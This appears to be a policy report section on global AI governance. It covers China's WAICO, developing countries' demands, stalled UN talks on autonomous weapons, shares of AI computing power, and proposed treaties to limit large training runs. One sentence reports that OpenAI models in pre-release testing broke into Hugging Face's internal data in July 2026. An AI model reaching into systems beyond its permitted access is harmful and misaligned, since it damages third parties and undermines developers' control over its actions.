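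By November there were 38 signatories. China's foreign ministry said China had been the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. That month the Russian prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement, according to the broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru writes that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the decree and may have confused the two.

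The agreement founds an organisation, WAICO, and its published aims do not include restricting anyone's AI. WAICO is meant to help countries of the global South develop and govern AI, with respect for sovereignty and equality, and it is open to every state. China launched it at a conference in Shanghai. The conference's fifteen-point statement, reprinted in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), calls for leading companies to develop AI "with prudence" and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention weapons or armed forces.

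Experts at the Brookings meeting dismissed WAICO as mostly for show, with few African participants and no Western ones. But ten of the first 29 signatories were African, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo soon followed. The experts were right about the West, since no member of the G7 or the EU has joined, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. They added that China had so far helped other countries less through diplomatic commitments than by releasing open models, which governments can download without joining anything.

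China has also invited the United States to join WAICO, although commentators see it as a competitor to Pax Silica (UA.News, citing the *South China Morning Post*). Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Brazil signed the WAICO agreement a month after taking part in the G7 summit as a partner. For such governments, WAICO is a second source of technology and money, and joining does not commit them to China's side.

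### What developing countries ask for

The fullest joint statement of their demands comes from the Group of 77, founded in 1964 to promote developing countries' economic interests. *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva, calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue".

The group wants permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres instead of occasional training courses. It also asks for technology transfer, fair access to data and infrastructure, and new voluntary funding. According to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, Iran asked for affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing power and models at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures" (its usual term for sanctions).

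The group argues that governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable shape it, and calls the UN the most legitimate forum. The South Centre told the same Geneva meeting that discussions would be legitimate only if the global South had an equal voice. It also wanted governments to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource. Travel is a more practical obstacle, and in April 2026 the G77 asked for travel support so that officials from developing countries could attend.

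**Safety.** The group accepts the need for transparency, accountability and human oversight, but insists that countries also receive the means to implement them. Before the dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. The figures combine rich and poor governments, so they do not prove that developing countries care less about safety. A government without computing power or trained regulators may reasonably see capacity-building as the first step towards safety.

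The G77 statement does not mention limits on military AI, probably because the General Assembly had excluded the subject from the dialogue. Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless called for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the dialogue. At the WAICO summit, Iran demanded action against the military use of AI and claimed that the United States and Israel had used AI in the attack on a school in Minab. Iran had also raised the attack at the NPT review conference in May. Because Iran is a party to the war, its claim about the role of AI needs independent evidence. Other governments raise military AI mainly in separate talks on autonomous weapons.

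Most of these countries want AI, unlike nuclear weapons, so their case is closer to the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology than to its promise of disarmament. The group also asks others to respect its members' "policy space", which suggests that many would be wary of binding rules on their own AI industries.

### Why the leading states prefer small groups

The usual practical argument for leaving most states out is that a few countries control most of the technology. If the panel's figures are right, an agreement between the United States and China would cover about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Two governments can also keep test results secret more easily than 193 can, and an attacker could learn from some of those results what a model can do.

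British officials gave another reason when they declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The UN consultations lend this some support, since a forum where most governments put capacity first will probably spend less time on dangerous models. But the UN panel, which represents every region, covered security and the slow progress of methods for controlling AI, so a forum with broad membership can still address safety.

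Trump goes further and rejects global regulation in any forum. His administration wants to preserve an American lead, which Bessent called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Giving more states a seat or improving the text would not meet these objections.

None of these reasons justifies withholding news of an accident from other states it could affect. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing before release broke into the internal data of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers in many countries share AI models. Under the September agreement, Washington could now warn Beijing of such an incident through a dedicated channel, but it has not offered the same to Brazil or Nigeria.

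## Whether excluded states could build rival AI norms

States with little say in AI rules could write a treaty on autonomous weapons without the leading military powers, much as states without nuclear weapons wrote the nuclear ban treaty. They could also outlaw training very large AI models, but most of the world's computing power is outside their territory, and many of them want more advanced AI.

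### Conditions from the nuclear record

Five conditions helped states without nuclear weapons to write the regional zone treaties and the 2017 ban. AI meets some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear ban treaty | Autonomous weapons | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum that votes | The General Assembly convened the talks | The Assembly votes on the subject every year, but the main talks need consensus | The Assembly could vote, but it created its AI bodies by consensus |
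| A practice that members can give up cheaply | Members had no bombs | Many members would have few such weapons, but could afford them | Few states can train the largest models, but most want to use them |
| Existing law to build on | The NPT and the laws of war | The laws of war and treaties on particular weapons | Human rights law and some regional rules |
| A core group of governments with campaigners | Austria, Mexico and others, with ICAN and the Red Cross | Seven governments, with Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross | Campaigners, but no comparable group of governments |
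| Entry into force without the holders | Any fifty states could bring it into force | Possible | Possible, but the largest developers would be free to continue |

Willing governments can choose a forum that decides by vote and write a treaty that takes effect once a fixed number of states have ratified it, but they cannot so easily change what they would have to give up under a ban. Most members of the nuclear ban treaty gave up very little by joining. With AI, the sacrifice would depend on what the treaty forbids. Kenya, for example, would lose little by outlawing training runs that it could not afford anyway, but a great deal by refusing to use the resulting models in its hospitals and banks.

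### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when, or where. Some of these weapons use AI, and others rely on simpler sensors. The laws of war already apply to all of them, but no treaty specifically covers them.

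The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laser protocol is an encouraging precedent because governments agreed on it in 1995, before any army had widely used the weapon. A new protocol takes effect once twenty states accept it, and it binds only the states that do. But the convention's 128 parties adopt protocols by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol, even though it could simply decline to join.

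The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. They agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, but their 2021 review conference failed to open treaty negotiations. They later gave a group of government experts until the end of 2026 to draw up elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts agreed on these elements in September 2026.

#### Regional declarations and General Assembly votes

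Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also worked outside the convention. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. Caribbean states issued their own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and West African states did so in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Austria hosted an international conference in Vienna the same month. The regional texts resemble the early humanitarian statements on nuclear weapons more than the zone treaties, because the signatories asked for global rules and did not ban autonomous weapons from their own territory.

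In the General Assembly's First Committee, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The United States voted in favour in the first two years and against in the third. On 29 October 2026 the count was 163, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Support has therefore been wide but has not grown, although the resolutions now call for more. The 2023 resolution mainly requested a report on governments' views, while the International Committee of the Red Cross describes the 2026 vote as a call to negotiate an instrument.

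These votes overstate the number of states that are ready for a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 governments wanted binding rules soon, so some sixty others voted for a resolution but had not called for such rules. Similarly, more states vote for the nuclear ban treaty each year than have joined it.

#### The November 2026 review conference

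In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that their proposal left the prohibitions to the negotiators, who were to start from the experts' elements. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower version, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

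The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Delegates gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument "by consensus" and to recommend whether it should be binding. They kept Schialer's deadline but dropped his commitment to negotiate a protocol.

Russia led the opposition and used procedural objections to delay the talks from the first day. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept, though the United States also resisted a binding treaty. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the *Guardian*'s report, is inconsistent about America's allies. It lists European and NATO states among those open to a new protocol, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. A government could be open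 to a protocol in principle and still not want to promise one now.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result of the talks on autonomous weapons a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The title of Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) overstates the setback, because the experts can now draft an instrument, whereas their previous mandate only let them list its elements. But Russia can still block the outcome in 2028. The draft itself may be more useful, because supporters could take it to another forum.

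### A treaty outside the convention

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly to convene a conference that decides by vote. The Assembly would also admit states that have not joined the convention. In Geneva, Egypt's delegates shouted at the conference president on the last day because several of these states had been excluded from the negotiations.

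The core group includes Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, which sponsored the 2016 resolution that led to the nuclear ban treaty. Beatrice Fihn, who directed ICAN during that campaign, now runs Lex International, which advocates for international law. She criticised the two-year extension as "pushing the can down the road". The core group also includes Belgium, which hosts American nuclear weapons and stayed out of the nuclear ban. Some American allies may therefore accept rules on autonomous weapons that they would not accept on nuclear weapons, since their defence does not yet depend on machines that choose their own targets.

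That could change quickly. An autonomous drone costs far less than a nuclear weapon, and a small army facing a larger one may see drones as a way to offset its shortage of soldiers. Fear of Russia has already turned several European states against the landmine ban. Governments may be more willing to renounce autonomous weapons before their armed forces have built plans around them, which is a reason not to wait until 2028. But many hesitant governments will probably not join another process until the two-year one has failed.

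Stop Killer Robots wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would be stricter than anything Russia or the United States currently accepts. It would be difficult to verify, because a software update could remove the need for a person to approve an attack without changing how a drone looks. Members would still have to write the rule into their military manuals and purchasing contracts, and those that export weapons would have to stop selling prohibited ones.

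### Four routes for advanced AI

The UN General Assembly could convene a conference to adopt, by majority vote, a ban on training AI models above a set amount of computation, as it did to ban nuclear weapons. This would produce the strictest rules, at least for members. But no majority has asked for such a ban. Supporters of a nuclear ban already had regional groups behind them when they went to the Assembly in 2016, while developing countries' joint statements on AI put access first.

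Neighbouring states could agree on regional AI rules, starting with whichever governments were ready, as Latin American governments did for nuclear weapons at Tlatelolco. They could forbid the stationing of autonomous weapons or set conditions on the use of AI by police and banks. Their rules on such uses would probably be stricter than those of the leading powers. Their rules on data centres could easily be looser, because governments compete to host them. Few governments regretted turning away foreign missiles, but Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. A region that banned large training runs would risk losing such projects to its neighbours.

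China's World AI Cooperation Organization already exists, and its purpose is to spread AI technology. It is likely to produce looser rules, or technical standards that favour Chinese products. Exclusion can also weaken control without a rival institution. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that America's tiered limits on chip exports might create a separate base of AI technology and encourage open-source development, with China leading both.

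**Refusal of inspection.** No international body inspects AI developers, so for now states can refuse only American conditions. Under the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, companies would need a licence to ship top AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil, though American companies could avoid this by filing monthly reports. Data centres anywhere would need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. A host government could respond by forbidding local companies to disclose their customers, which would weaken the rules by making breaches harder to find.

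On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of the companies that buy Nvidia's chips so that his officials could enforce the American curbs. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. States that refused the Additional Protocol could still buy reactors from several suppliers, but a country that refuses American terms for AI chips has no comparable alternative. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Chinese chips improve, refusing American terms will become easier.

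### How much computing power a ban would cover

If the 122 states that adopted the nuclear ban treaty outlawed AI training above some threshold on their territory, the ban would probably cover only a small share of the world's AI computing power. Neither the United States nor China adopted the treaty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries.

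The 122 have only part of that remainder, which also includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada. If they had half of it, which is probably generous, the ban would cover 9 per cent of the world's capacity, and if they had a quarter, 4.5 per cent. An older count of large computing clusters, from May 2025, puts the share of all countries outside the United States and China at only about 10 per cent. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of such data, gives the European Union less than 5 per cent and all remaining countries 5 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, so the outsiders' true share may be even smaller.

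Under the ban, the owners of these chips could still use them to run existing models or train smaller ones. The ban also would not stop the companies that own them from training large models in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many supercomputers remotely. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If Malaysia forbade one of them to train a large model there, the company could do so in Texas.

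Chinese developers would find it harder to move. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips dos EUA* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented sites abroad to supply about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026. Three-quarters of those sites are in Southeast Asia. If capacity is spread evenly among the sites, the region would hold nearly a fifth of what Chinese companies use. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand voted for the nuclear ban, though Singapore abstained. A training ban by the 122 might therefore constrain China more than the United States, which would make it look less neutral than its sponsors intended.

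#### Adding suppliers and large markets

The coalition's share can't rise above 18 per cent unless one of the two leading powers joins, but some new members would bring other kinds of influence.

| Coalition | Share of capacity on its territory | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The 122 states | Perhaps 5 to 9% | Sites for data centres |
| Plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Under 18% | Chip-making machines, memory chips and most advanced chip production |
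| Plus the rest of the EU, the United Kingdom and India | Under 18% | Access to markets with about two billion more people |
| Plus China | Up to about 28% | Access to the Chinese market and some key minerals |

The suppliers matter most. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. The computing performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled about every nine months, so developers need a constant supply of new hardware. If the suppliers stopped selling, American companies would keep the chips they had but could not continue to expand their computing power at that pace.

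These governments are also the least likely to act against Washington. All four depend on the United States for their security, and their companies earn a great deal from AI. ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington a way to retaliate.

A large market could regulate models that companies train elsewhere. The EU's AI Act already imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations if their developers offer them in Europe. A coalition could ban sales of models above such a threshold. Developers would have to weigh the lost revenue against the value of a larger model, and some would leave the market. European companies and voters would have to accept weaker tools than their American counterparts used.

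#### Why a small gap would matter

The share of capacity covered says little about whether a ban would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a limit of 10^24 operations for any training run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them would reach the limit in about 29 days:

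10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A coalition that controlled 99 per cent of them would leave 150,000 outside. Used together for a single training run, those chips could pass the limit in under five hours. A limit this low would need nearly every state with a modest data centre to comply, including both leading powers. A higher limit would leave fewer sites to monitor but permit more capable models.

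The distribution of computing power may also change. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that a planned American-Emirati campus in Abu Dhabi could hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by 2030, more than the world had in early 2026. Large sites are also planned in Saudi Arabia. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both voted for the nuclear ban treaty, but they have invested so heavily in AI that they are unlikely to outlaw large training runs.

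### Proposals for middle powers

Middle powers are countries that have large economies but do not lead in AI, such as Canada, Brazil and South Korea. Two very different ideas about what they should do appeared in 2025 and 2026.

AI-safety researchers have proposed that excluded states form a coalition to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The plan would take effect once members accounted for 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying their AI services. Penalties would rise with the danger of an outsider's research, from stricter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.

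The 122 states have well over a fifth of the world's people but, on rough figures, somewhat less than a fifth of its output, so they would need at least one more large economy to meet the trigger. The trigger is a sensible response to a weakness of the nuclear ban treaty, whose first members had little economic influence over the nuclear-armed states. But sanctions on the United States would hurt most of the coalition's members more than they would hurt the United States. Critics add that Washington could press members one at a time and offer good terms to the first to leave. Defenders suggest heavy penalties for leaving, although these might deter governments from joining.

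The provision on self-defence is the weakest part of the plan. States without nuclear weapons could hardly threaten force against a nuclear-armed power, and most would reject the claim that a training run amounts to an armed attack. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran have also shown that, under such a doctrine, a weaker country suspected of dangerous research can itself be attacked.

The other idea is for middle powers to pool their money and build their own AI. A Brookings analysis concedes that no such group could match American spending, since five American companies alone expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. It recommends concentrating on critical and regulated services, where governments care more about security and legal control than about price. This might give members more freedom to set their own rules because they could refuse a foreign supplier's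 terms. But it would create another group with an interest in developing AI rather than stopping it.

MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an executive council, at first made up of only those two countries, would decide by unanimous consent and approve inspections at short notice. MIRI prefers the model of a military alliance between former rivals to that of a non-proliferation treaty (*The Coalition*, 2025).

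The draft would be fairer than the NPT in one important way, because its limits would also apply to the two leaders, but it would still give them control over the inspectors. Other states would have to open even small computing clusters to inspection, since the draft covers any with the equivalent of 16 H100s. A government that refused could repeat nearly everything the Non-Aligned Movement has said about the Additional Protocol, and it would also be protecting an AI industry it hoped to build.

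### Arguments for and against a rival norm

Supporters of a rival AI treaty can argue that excluded states have more leverage than they had over nuclear weapons in 2016. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies in a few countries, several of them outside the United States and China. AI companies, unlike nuclear weapons programs, also need foreign customers. A treaty could start with uses that governments can observe, such as weapons, policing and decisions about public benefits, and leave rules on training until later. Each member could enforce the rules at home. Even if the countries with the leading developers never joined, those developers would have to adapt their products for countries that did.

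Excluded states also have reason to start early on AI norms. Governments agreed on the nuclear ban more than seventy years after the first bomb, by which time the nuclear-armed states had built their defence around nuclear weapons. Many uses of AI are still new, and fewer institutions depend on them.

The main argument against expecting such a norm is that outsiders want AI more than they ever wanted the bomb. Most governments saw no use for nuclear weapons and felt safer if their neighbours had none. AI could improve medicine, farming and public services, so a state that renounced it would forgo these benefits every year while its neighbours gained them. The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, where governments can ban a narrow military use and keep all other uses of AI.

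Open models weaken controls on training in another way. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), anyone with enough hardware can copy and modify it, and no treaty can recall the copies. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American models lead Chinese ones, many of them open, by about six and a half months. He also cites a joint American and British assessment that Kimi K3, a leading open Chinese model, was well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. States that banned large training runs could therefore keep using fairly advanced AI. They would give up less under the ban, but it would do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. To stop that spread, they would have to restrict releases by Chinese developers, on whom many of them rely for affordable models.

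Outsiders' growing capacity could also make it harder for the leaders to reach an agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the United States and China could plausibly build a system of restraint now and bring their allies into it, but that this will be more difficult if AI development spreads to more countries and fewer states align with either power. That spread would also give India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates an AI programme that the leading powers would have to bargain over. Most members of the nuclear ban treaty have no nuclear programme that gives them similar leverage.
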